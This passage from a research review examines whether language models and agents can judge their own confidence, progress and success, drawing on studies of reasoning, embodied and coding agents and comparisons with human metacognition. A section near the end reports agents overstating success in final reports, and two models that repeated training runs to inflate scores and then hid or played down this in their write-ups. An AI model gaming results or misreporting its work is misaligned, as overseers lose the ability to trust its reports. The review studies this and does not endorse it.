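They then fine-tuned four models to predict this confidence from unfinished chains of thought. The training did not reward shorter reasoning, and afterwards the models did not write confidence figures while reasoning. They still used 10% to 19% fewer tokens on average, at about the same accuracy. The researchers repeated the training on two of the models with other targets.

| What the model learned to predict | Change in tokens, Gemma-4-E2B | Change in tokens, Nemotron-Nano-8B |
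|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the trial answer | −11.7% | −9.7% |
| Position in the chain | −7.3% | +1.3% |
| Whether the trial answer was right | +5.9% | −2.9% |
| Confidence figures in shuffled order | −0.1% | +4.0% |

Learning about position shortened Gemma's reasoning somewhat, but its accuracy fell by about two points, and Nemotron's reasoning did not get shorter. The decision to stop therefore seems more closely linked to confidence than to position, at least in these two small models.

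### What makes a model go back

Kumaran and colleagues showed that confidence affects whether a model passes on a question, but left open whether it plays a similar part during long reasoning. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, tested this in three open 32-billion-parameter models. They located every sentence in which a model arrived at an answer and could have stopped. About 87% of the reasoning chains contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer about eight times per chain. A word like "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" immediately followed at least half of the proposals before the last one.

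At each proposal, the researchers asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9, and they built a steering direction from the contrast between high and low ratings. Adding this direction after a proposal in Qwen 3 32B lowered the probability that the next word would signal a change of mind by 22 percentage points, and subtracting it raised that probability by 42. When the steering continued from a proposal partway through the reasoning, the three models wrote on average about 1,300 fewer tokens with the direction added and 2,500 more with it subtracted, with little loss of accuracy.

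The effect ran mostly one way. A second direction, built from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones, changed how likely the models were to go back but had much less effect on the confidence they stated. So whatever underlies a confidence report can influence whether the model continues, but other things can too. *The Halt Vector* (2026) gives another example, a direction in a smaller model that shortens reasoning when added. This direction controls only how to stop, and the right time to stop comes from a separate signal based on when the model could already answer if forced to.

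Without steering, stated confidence was a poor guide to whether a model would stop. The rank correlation between the two was 0.15, out of a possible maximum of about 0.59. In two of the models, the hidden state's position along the confidence direction was a better guide. On a balanced test set, this position had correlations of 0.49 and 0.64 with stopping, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for stated confidence. In chains that ended in a wrong answer, stated confidence barely correlated with stopping (0.09 and −0.03), but the position still did (0.36 and 0.58). In the third model, the position did not correlate with stopping.

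A model's hidden states can contain information relevant to its decision to stop that its stated confidence does not convey. Cheng and colleagues caution that steering shows what effect the direction can have, but models may not normally rely on it to the same extent. They also found reasoning chains that ended with remarks such as "Given how much time I have spent", followed by an answer that sounded unsure. According to Ackerman's Diminishing Criterion Model, people also settle for less confidence as time passes. If models do the same, the amount they have already written both predicts and affects their decision to stop.

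### Stuck or still exploring

A model's reasoning may stop changing because it has reached the answer or because it is stuck. Yan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *UPAIR*, try to distinguish these cases by combining a measure of uncertainty with a measure of change. They measure uncertainty by giving the text so far to a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters and calculating how widely its probabilities spread over the possible answers. They measure change mainly by the angle between the reasoning model's average hidden state before and after each paragraph. If uncertainty is high, they classify a chain of reasoning that is still changing as healthy and one that has stopped changing as stuck. If uncertainty is low and the chain has stopped changing, they classify it as ready to end.

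Across three models and five benchmarks, the method classified 64.3% of the chains that would end in a wrong answer as stuck, and 5.4% of those that would end in a right one. In a further analysis in the same paper, which used a helper model of the same size, the rates were 82.1% and 32.9%, so the rate of false alarms is in doubt.

The measure of change also depends on length, because Yan and colleagues average over the whole text so far. When n tokens are followed by a paragraph of s tokens, the average moves by:

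change in average = s / (n + s) × (average of the new paragraph − old average)

A paragraph of 50 tokens makes up 9% of the average when it follows 500 tokens, but only 1% when it follows 5,000. The signal therefore shrinks as the text grows, even if the reasoning keeps producing new ideas. Part of what the method detects may be that the text is long and the answer is still unclear, which is a sign that the reasoning is going badly. Comparing the method with one that uses only length and uncertainty would show what the hidden states add.

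The diagnosis seems useful for deciding when to intervene. QwQ-32B solved 15 of 30 competition problems without intervention. It solved 20, including all of the original 15, when the researchers adjusted the probabilities of words like "wait" only in chains classified as stuck. It solved 12 when they made the same kind of adjustment on a fixed schedule in every chain. The sample is small, but the results suggest that reconsidering can help or hurt depending on when it happens. Half of UPAIR's diagnosis comes from another model reading QwQ-32B's text, so UPAIR is not evidence that QwQ-32B itself can tell when reconsidering would help.

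### What "wait" and "aha" mark

DeepSeek drew attention to an "aha moment" when it published its R1 models, in which a model wrote "Wait" and re-evaluated its approach. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for such moments in more than a million chains of thought, mostly from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A second model judged that only 6.31% of the chains switched to a different strategy partway through.

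In the smallest model, the relation between switching and accuracy depended on the task. On mathematics, chains with a switch were right 14.4% of the time and those without 32.7%, though the gap narrowed to about eight points when chains on the same problems were compared. Even that gap doesn't show that switching caused the failures, since the model may switch because its reasoning is already going badly. On crossword clues, chains with a switch were right more often (20.1% against 9.6%). The figures for all tasks combined, 2.57% with a switch and 16.44% without, are misleading because many of the switches came from sliding-block puzzles that the model almost never solved.

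The researchers also had the model answer again after a prompt that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, as the model corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong ones. Another attempt under the original conditions would be no more accurate on average, so the prompt must have helped. The model could correct many of its errors but rarely attempted to without being prompted.

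Newer models write such remarks more often but don't always act on them. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin et al., 2026) tested eleven models on 400 rebuses, puzzles that spell out a phrase in pictures and arrangements of characters. An apparent reconsideration counted as a real revision only if it had an identifiable trigger and changed the model's answer, evidence or checking based on clues in the puzzle. The share that qualified ranged from 14.7% for Kimi K2.6 to 67.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models are hard to compare, however, because the recorded reasoning averaged about 105 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol and over 2,700 for Kimi K2.6.

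Models found better interpretations but then dropped between 7.7% and 60.2% of them, depending on the model. In 33% to 67% of the chains in which a model explicitly noticed a conflict between its answer and the clues, it made no effective revision.

Guo and colleagues tested whether earlier reasoning was hindering two Qwen models. When a model noticed such a conflict, they deleted its reasoning up to that point, leaving only the puzzle and a summary of the evidence. This reduced how often Qwen 3.7 Plus kept its wrong answer from 57% to 25%, but increased how often it found the right one only from 10% to 18%. Noticing that an answer was wrong evidently did little to help the model find a better one.

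A model may also write out a check without using the result. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested this by slightly altering the numbers in one step of the model's reasoning and measuring how much the probability of its final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too, then averaged the sizes of the two changes to score the step. If the probability went from 0.90 to 0.88 in the first case and from 0.30 to 0.10 in the second, the score would be (0.02 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.11.

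On a mathematics benchmark, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. These "decorative" steps included some self-checks. In one example, Zhao and colleagues corrupted the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. A low score doesn't always mean that a check wasn't real, since one that confirms a settled answer has little effect on it. But the researchers could sometimes make a model use a check it had ignored, and correct its error, by steering the hidden states at that step. The check was worded the same either way, so a reader could not have told from the text whether the model would use it.

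## Whether an agent can tell how far it has got and whether it will succeed

A model that only reasons changes nothing but its own text, while an agent also takes actions, which sometimes fail. Suppose an agent has to put a key on a table and drops it on the way. It will report that the key is on the table if its progress reports follow what it meant to do, or a setback if they follow what happened. Agent tasks are useful for testing this because an experimenter can often compare a report with the state of the environment at that moment, which is rarely possible for a half-finished chain of thought.

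### Four reports on the same run

*EmbodiedMonitor* tests eight models as they control a character in simulated rooms: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro. Each task has requirements that the simulator can check, such as eating some bread and then lying down. In every round, the model receives an image from the character's point of view, a text description of the character and the objects in view, and a history of its own actions and earlier reports. It makes its reports and then picks an action.

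| Report | When the model gives it | What it states |
|---|---|---|
| Final-outcome forecast | Before the start and in every round | Which requirements it will have met by the end |
| Current-progress judgement | In every round | Which requirements it has met so far |
| Process-change judgement | In every round | Whether the last action brought progress, no change or a regression |
| Retrospective assessment | After the end | Which requirements it met |

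The forecasts and the retrospective assessment are about the outcome, and the other two reports are about the process. The model gives a confidence with each report. For a list of requirements, this is the probability it assigns to the list being exactly right.

The researchers built in 17 kinds of hidden disturbance to catch models that assume their actions have worked. A door may fail to open, a walk may stop short of its target, or an object may fall from the character's hand. The model gets no error message, but the next image and description usually show what happened. Each model attempted the same 100 tasks, with up to 15 rounds per task. Runs averaged slightly less than one disturbance each, and about half had none.

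### Opposite trends in progress and forecasts

Before starting, the models generally predicted they would meet nearly every requirement. They lowered their forecasts during the run, which brought them closer to the actual result. All eight models were more accurate after the run than before it, but they still tended to overestimate what they had achieved.

Late in the run, the models overstated the share of requirements they had met by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points, a larger error than at the beginning. Seven of the eight also became less confident, but their confidence fell by less than their accuracy. Gemini's confidence stayed between 96% and 97% throughout.

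The difficulty of judging progress and of forecasting success changes during a run, so these trends do not show that models are better at judging outcomes than progress. At the start, a model can easily and correctly report that it has done nothing yet, but its forecast has to allow for everything that could go wrong. Later, progress is harder to judge because the model has to check which requirements it has met and whether the earlier ones still hold, while the outcome is easier to forecast because less remains uncertain. By the end, the two questions are nearly the same, and the models were too optimistic about both.

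The format also makes the early forecasts look more optimistic than they are. Suppose a task has two requirements, each with an independent 60% chance of success. The most likely result is that the model meets both (0.6 × 0.6 = 36%), so the best guess is to name both, even though the model will meet only 60% of the requirements on average. The confidence the models attached to their lists is a better test, but it was also too high. The calibration error of forecasts made before the start ranged from 0.14 for GPT-6.1 Terra to 0.55 for DeepSeek.

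### False progress and missed setbacks

The process-change judgements give some idea of why the models overestimated their progress. The models recognised real progress fairly well. Their errors were mostly reporting progress when nothing had changed and failing to notice when they had lost progress.

In one run, the model had to find and eat bread, then lie down. A disturbance made the character drop the bread. In the next observation, the character's hand was empty, its hunger level was unchanged, and the bread was visible on the floor. The model reasoned that the empty hand suggested the character had finished eating, and reported progress with 88% confidence. It should have reported a regression, since the character no longer held the bread. An empty hand would be expected after a meal, but the model overlooked the unchanged hunger level and the bread on the floor, which didn't fit that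 explanation.

Models can also miss a setback because their reasoning is focused on something else. DeepSeek correctly reported progress when its character picked up a mop. When a disturbance made the character drop it, the model noted that the mopping had failed and that the character had not yet sat down, as the task required. Both points were true but not new, and the model reported no change. Its confidence was 99% both times.

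The researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol sort the false reports of progress by cause. In 71% of GPT-6 Luna's false reports and 67% of DeepSeek's, the model had acted on the wrong object. One model, for example, ate an aubergine and counted it as the bread. In more than half of GPT-6.1 Terra's, the model had acted on the right object but hadn't met the task's conditions. Other reports counted preparation, such as opening a cupboard to look inside, or counted again something that was already true. Many of these mistakes are about what the task requires rather than what happened, so better perception alone would not prevent them. GPT-6.1 Sol was also one of the eight models tested, so its sorting may have blind spots.

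False reports of progress are also linked to changes in forecasts. When a model reported progress and kept its forecast unchanged, its confidence in the forecast rose on average, though by less if the report was false. When a model made a false report and revised its forecast, the share of requirements it predicted would be met by the end rose by 30.6 points, and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.3 points. Misjudging one step may therefore distort the forecast, but the researchers did not insert false reports to test this, so a single misreading of the scene could have caused both errors.

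The forecasts do respond to real events. All eight models generally became more confident when they first saw an object they needed and less confident after an explicit error message. The models changed the content of the forecast in only 12.5% of rounds, but when they did, its accuracy improved by 36 to 59 points on average.

### What confidence still shows within a run

A model could get a good AUROC across many runs by being more confident on easy tasks, so the researchers also calculated AUROC within each run that contained both correct and incorrect reports, and averaged the results.

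| Confidence in | Lowest model | Median of the eight | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current progress | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| The effect of the last action | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| The final outcome | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Most models were therefore more confident in their correct reports than in their incorrect ones, even on a single task.

However, position in the run could account for part of this. Progress judgements became less accurate as a run went on, so a model that lowered its confidence slightly every round would score above 0.5 without evaluating anything. Forecasts became more accurate, so raising confidence every round would have the same effect. Comparing the scores with those of a rule that uses only the round number would show how much of the signal the round number doesn't explain.

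Gemini's confidence in its reports about the effect of its last action was no better than chance at separating right reports from wrong ones. When the researchers rescaled the confidence to match Gemini's past accuracy, all the values fell into one bin and the calibration error dropped from 0.20 to 0.0003, but the confidence became no more informative.

### Agents that report too little

Agents can also understate their progress. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had models handle simulated customer support for a telephone company. Each message to the customer had to end with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but the task unfinished, or completed. The researchers worked out the correct label from the state of the simulated systems. Until the agent had changed something, they accepted either of the first two labels, since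 the system state is the same for both.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right label more than 90% of the time before acting and almost 90% of the time after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels were for a stage the agent had already passed.

Some of these errors may arise because two labels can fit the same step. An agent that has fixed one of three faults and then asks the customer about the next is both in the middle of the task and gathering information. The errors were concentrated in tasks with several faults, which fits this explanation. They are therefore weaker evidence than the dropped bread case that a model has lost track of its work.

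Newer models labelled their progress more accurately than older ones in the middle of a task, but less accurately at the end. GPT-6 Astra's mid-task labels were all correct once the researchers had removed some stray formatting, but only 48% were correct after completion, and the wrong ones all named an earlier stage. It may have been waiting for the customer to confirm that the problem was gone. Wang and colleagues found that wrong labels were more common before the customer had confirmed this, although they caution that this does not establish the cause.

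In a separate set of scripted tasks, the circumstances changed but the amount of finished work stayed the same. The agent lost a tool it needed, and the remaining step was assigned to another system. The share of reports in which agents wrongly called the task complete rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. An agent might reasonably mean that its own part is over, but anyone who takes "completed" to describe the task would be misled.

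### A second instance reads the record

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempt 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. They asked for the probability of success before the work, at three points during it, and after the model had produced its patch (its changes to the code).

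A fresh instance of the same model, not the agent that did the work, gave these estimates after reading the task and, depending on the stage, part of the trajectory or the finished patch. It could look through the files but not run the tests. Because it had no access to the original agent's hidden states, its estimates show what a reader of equal ability can infer from the record.

| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
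|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% of the way through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the patch, when asked to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Almost all of the averages are too high, and seeing the finished work did not clearly improve the estimates. The AUROC before the work was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. After the patch it was 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55, though with only 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reader, who stops thinking about how hard the task is.

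Average confidence on tasks that succeeded stayed within about five points of average confidence on tasks that failed, so the fall in confidence during the work does not seem to reflect growing awareness of failure. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the successes (by 46 points) than on the failures (by 38).

### Do the forecasts drift?

The average of calibrated forecasts for the same runs should stay roughly constant as the runs progress. Claude's average starts at 64%, falls to 17% and rises back to 61%, which suggests that its forecasts are miscalibrated.

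The property holds only approximately for the three estimates in the middle, because 75% of the way through a run depends on how long the run turns out to be. Suppose half of all runs succeed after four steps and the other half fail after eight, and nothing else distinguishes them. A perfect forecaster says 50% until step four, and 0% for any run that continues beyond it. The 75% point is step three in a successful run and step six in a failed one, so the average forecast there is:

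0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 0% = 25%

The average has dropped from 50% to 25% even though the forecaster made no mistake. Zollo and Zemel (2025) point out the same difficulty with robots in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, since the percentage of a task completed also depends on the task's total length, which nobody knows until the end.

This effect cannot explain much of what happened on the programming tasks. In the example, the average falls only because the forecaster has recognised the failures and so gives them much lower forecasts than the successes. The models' forecasts differed little between successes and failures. The estimates made before the work and after the patch don't depend on run length, and they were also far too high.

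A simpler explanation for the dip in the middle may be the wording of the prompts. The researchers used a different prompt at each stage, and during the work they asked the reader to consider whether there were signs of confusion. Half-finished work may also look worse than it is. Asking the same question at every stage would show how much the wording matters.

### Asking for bugs

The estimates at the bottom of the table come from a prompt that told the reader to look for bugs before giving a probability. In one task, a patch that was supposed to make a library catalogue return an additional identifier failed. The ordinary reader saw a sensible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of working. The reader told to look for bugs gave it 25%, having found that another part of the code would still leave the identifier out.

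The new prompt improved calibration for all three models, but lowering the average estimate improves calibration whenever most estimates are too high. Kaddour and colleagues therefore checked whether the estimates fell further on patches that failed than on patches that succeeded.

| Drop in the average estimate | Patches that worked | Patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
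| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT simply became more pessimistic. Rescaling its original estimates to fit the results reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. Gemini and Claude seem to have found real problems in some of the bad patches, although neither difference was statistically significant. If they did, the information was already in the patch, and the ordinary question hadn't led the models to look for it.

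### Asking the agent while it works

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten OpenAI and Claude models attempt 499 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model gave the probability that it would eventually succeed.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked through a task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected forecasts to improve as the models got to know it. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues' checkpoints don't depend on the final length of the run, so the drift is clearer evidence of miscalibration than in Kaddour and colleagues' study, as long as the average includes runs that have already ended.

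The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below where it had started. Their confidence at first rose faster on tasks they would go on to solve than on tasks they would fail, which made the two easier to tell apart. But their confidence on the tasks they would fail kept rising, so the gap closed. One would expect this if confidence partly reflects how much work the agent has done, regardless of its quality. Most of the OpenAI models became slightly better at telling the two kinds of task apart as they worked. The reasoning models were no better than the others.

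The working agents' confidence tended to rise, while that of the readers in Kaddour and colleagues' study fell. An agent may judge its own work more favorably than a reader does, but the two studies also used different models, tasks and prompts. Asking both the agent and a fresh instance about the same runs would be a fairer comparison, and would test whether the agent has any information that isn't in the record.

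Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. With a probability p of success, the expected profit is:

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1)

A contract is therefore worth accepting if p is above 50%. The researchers chose contracts so that the model could complete half of them, and told it the result each time it accepted one. After eight contracts, every model still gave an average probability above 50%. Some, such as Claude Sonnet 3.5, nevertheless learned to turn down about half of the contracts and made more money, mainly because they became more cautious rather than better at telling which contracts they could complete.

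The models' choices were broadly consistent with the probabilities they stated, once the researchers accounted for the models' risk aversion. This suggests that the stated probabilities are connected to whatever guides the models' decisions. But these probabilities were inflated, and the models lost money by acting on them.

### Training forecasts on the final result

The poor forecasts might improve with training. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to give, along with each action, the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. The main tests used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Training rewards for single answers compare confidence with whether that answer is right. Here every step gets its label from the end of the attempt, with Y equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure:

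reward for a step = 1 − (stated confidence − Y)²

In an attempt that fails, a step with a stated confidence of 80% earns 0.36 and one with 30% earns 0.91, even if the action at that step was a good one. The model makes six attempts at each task, and the training compares every step with the average for the group:

advantage = (Y − share of the six that succeeded) + (reward for the step − average reward)

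Training makes steps with a positive advantage more likely. The first part trains the model to complete tasks, and the second trains it to predict whether it will succeed. The actual reward also includes small terms for correct formatting and for avoiding extreme or uniform confidence.

An agent's forecasts can get a good AUROC because they reflect which tasks are easy, how well the current attempt is going, or just the number of steps so far. Suppose an agent always says 80% on an easy task and 20% on a hard one, and that four out of five attempts succeed on the easy task and one out of five on the hard one. Comparing all the successes with all the failures gives an AUROC of 0.8, but comparing only attempts at the same task gives 0.5, because the agent makes the same forecast whether the attempt will succeed or fail.

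Hathidara therefore reports several versions of AUROC. The table covers the first three steps of each ALFWorld attempt and gives the range across four training variants.

| Comparison | What can raise the score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any success with any failure | All three | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Average confidence on different tasks | Knowing which tasks are easy | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
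| Success and failure on the same task | Noticing how the attempt is going, or counting steps | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |

The improvement seems to lie in recognising which tasks the model will fail. Comparing attempts at the same task and the same step, so that counting steps could not help, showed no reliable improvement either. This fits the training method, because when all six attempts at a task fail, nothing in the group distinguishes a better attempt from a worse one, and the reward lowers confidence on that task from the first step. But only 15 to 20 tasks had both successes and failures, so the comparison could have missed a modest improvement.

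Step count seriously confounds longer comparisons because failed attempts tend to last longer, so most late steps come from failures. Over whole attempts, a rule that lowers confidence at every step, regardless of what happens, did better than the trained model, but over the first three steps it performed at chance.

Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Average confidence also fell, from 48% to between 8% and 16%, which is closer to the share of steps that belonged to successful attempts, about 6%. Much of the gain therefore came from learning that success is rare.

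Results were more encouraging in a second environment, the text adventure TextWorld. Training raised the AUROC for attempts at the same task by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the improvement disappeared over whole attempts. All attempts at a task begin with the same description, and the model states its confidence after choosing its first action but before seeing the result, so the difference at the first step must have come from the action it had just chosen. The first-step result is the best evidence in the study that a model can judge how an attempt is going, though a reader who saw the same opening move might judge it equally well.

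### Reports at the end of the work

Most people see only an agent's final report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 69.3% of the false or misleading claims it examines as overstatements of success. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. In another, an agent reported that a program should start normally, though it had not tested the program with its actual services.

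An agent that falsely reports "Done" may have misunderstood the request, as it may have in the first case, or it may have treated a passed test as proof of more than it tested. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. Because this is a share of misaligned episodes, it doesn't show how often self-reports are wrong overall.

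In some cases, we can see from the record that the agent had the right information. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a better way of training models. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that neither model had seen, from a recent paper by human researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved none.

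Both models' write-ups made their work look more successful than it was. When their ideas failed to help, the models repeated nearly identical training runs and used the best scores, which makes random variation look like progress. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, even when the method does nothing. The write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that these methods contributed little or drew on existing work.

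Owen and Bye report that both models had recognised in their reasoning that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Since both models had noted the problem while working, an inflated final report does not by itself show that an agent couldn't tell how the work had gone.

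## Where the comparison with human introspection holds and where it fails

People also overstate their work, and decades of psychology research have measured how often they misjudge their answers and their progress. If a model's mistakes about itself show that it can't introspect, similar mistakes would show that people can't either. Whether this is a good defence of models depends on what they have in common with people. A person and a model may behave alike, such as by rating an answer 90% likely to be right when the chance is 60%. They may share a mechanism, if both gave that rating because the answer came easily. Or they may share only the wording, as when both write "I'm stuck".

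### People and chatbots on the same tasks

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same five tasks between late 2023 and early 2025. Two were predicting football results and Oscar winners, and a third was identifying what quick hand-drawn sketches showed. The last two were trivia games with two options per question, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. The second trivia game was about life at an unnamed university, so nobody could look up the answers.

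In the last three tasks, the people and chatbots did a short practice round with feedback, estimated their score for the main round, completed it without feedback, and then estimated their score again. The sketch task had 164 people and 30 runs of each chatbot, and each trivia game had 110 people and 100 runs of each chatbot. The table gives averages.

| Task | Participant | Estimate before | Actual score | Estimate after |
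|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| General trivia (22) | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| University trivia (30) | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
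| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

Most of the estimates are too high, for both people and models. The clearest difference is in the sketch task, where people's estimates became more accurate after the round and ChatGPT's became less accurate. People's average error fell from 2.95 sketches to 2.36, while ChatGPT's rose from 1.47 to 3.67. Gemini recognised about one of 20 sketches, but afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14.

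Cash and colleagues conclude that people learn from doing a task and that models mostly don't. The evidence is mixed. Haiku's estimates improved in both trivia games, by 0.43 and 0.34 questions, while people's improved by a marginally significant 0.56 in one game and not at all in the other. Thirty runs of one model are more like one participant tested 30 times than like 30 people, so the conclusion about models is based on a handful of systems, all now several generations old. All eight newer models that controlled a character in simulated rooms judged their results more accurately after a run than before it.

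The trivia games don't reveal much about people's self-knowledge either. People got about 52% of the two-option questions right, so they were mostly guessing and had little basis for being more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Their confidence in single answers had an AUROC of 0.50 in the first game and 0.52 in the second. Sonnet reached 0.65 in the first game, but it also knew more of the answers. Steyvers and Peters (2025) point out in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that AUROC depends partly on accuracy and that the comparison doesn't correct for this.

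The sketches are a better test because people and ChatGPT were equally good at the task. Their confidence in single guesses also separated right from wrong about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.79 for people and 0.76 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's ratings therefore carried some information about which guesses were wrong, even though its estimate of the total got worse. One possible explanation is that its single ratings were all too high, which AUROC doesn't detect. If they averaged 80%, for example, a final estimate of 16 out of 20 would match them. The problem would then be overconfidence in single guesses rather than an inability to learn from the attempt.

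### Overconfidence without a shared cause

It may seem telling that people and models are both overconfident, but almost any imperfect judge will be overconfident on hard tasks. Suppose that a judge's confidence responds to difficulty only partly. If m is the judge's average success rate over all tasks, a the success rate on one kind of task, and k a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly confidence responds:

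confidence = m + k × (a − m)

overconfidence = confidence − a = (1 − k) × (m − a)

With m at 70% and k at 0.5, the judge is overconfident by 10 points on tasks with a 50% success rate and underconfident by 10 points on tasks with a 90% success rate. This holds whether the judge is a person, a model or a crude formula, so finding the pattern in both people and models doesn't show whether the same mechanism produces it.

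Models' confidence can differ from people's in how strongly it responds to difficulty and in what changes that response. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) asked models for their confidence in one prompt and for the answer in another. This reduced overconfidence and made the models' confidence respond to difficulty more like people's. Producing an answer seems to raise a model's confidence above what the question's difficulty warrants, much as reading a finished patch seemed to raise models' confidence in the programming study.

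Shared errors on particular items are better evidence of a shared mechanism. When Cash and colleagues averaged the results for each word that the sketches depicted, ChatGPT's overconfidence correlated with people's at 0.91. Easily misread drawings probably misled both. In the general trivia game, the correlations for the four models were between 0.01 and 0.11, but people's scores on those questions were mostly luck, so a high correlation was unlikely. In the university game, they were between 0.51 and 0.67. So people and models seem to share some cues, at least those that anyone can see in the question.

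### Private cues

Koriat distinguishes three kinds of cue. Some come from the task, such as how rough a drawing looks, and some from the circumstances, such as a time limit. Others, which he calls mnemonic, come from a person's own experience of the work, such as how easily a name came to mind. Cash and Oppenheimer argued in earlier work that chatbots almost certainly use cues from the task and almost certainly lack mnemonic cues, because these rely on feelings that machines don't have.

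That argument confuses the information in a cue with what it is like to have it. A person can judge from ease of recall how their own search went, and a model could have similar information without feeling anything. Two candidates are Gemma's stored estimate and the consistency that confidence tracked in the models of Yax and colleagues. Steyvers and Peters note the parallel with Koriat's theory that human confidence comes from self-consistency. The mechanisms may be alike, but only in which cue the judgement uses. When a researcher samples ten answers and counts how many agree, however, the researcher rather than the model uses the cue.

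People can use speed as a cue when they introspect, but models can use it only in a different form. A standard language model runs every token through the same layers, so there is no delay to notice within a single token. The number of tokens it writes before answering can serve as a substitute, but anyone reading the text can count them too.

Steyvers and Peters see a deeper difference in how people and models form confidence. Many researchers think that people separately evaluate the mental states that led to an answer. Steyvers and Peters suggest that models may not do this unless a prompt asks them to. Gemma formed its estimate before the instructions to rate confidence, which is some evidence against this suggestion. But Gemma could also judge answers it had not written, so it may be more like a person marking an exam paper than a person examining their own thinking.

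### Learning from past efforts

A person who has misjudged a hundred crossword clues can use that experience to judge the next one. A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so it starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones unless developers train it further or give it notes. Within a conversation, it can use results that are in the text, as some models did when they became more cautious in the contract experiment.

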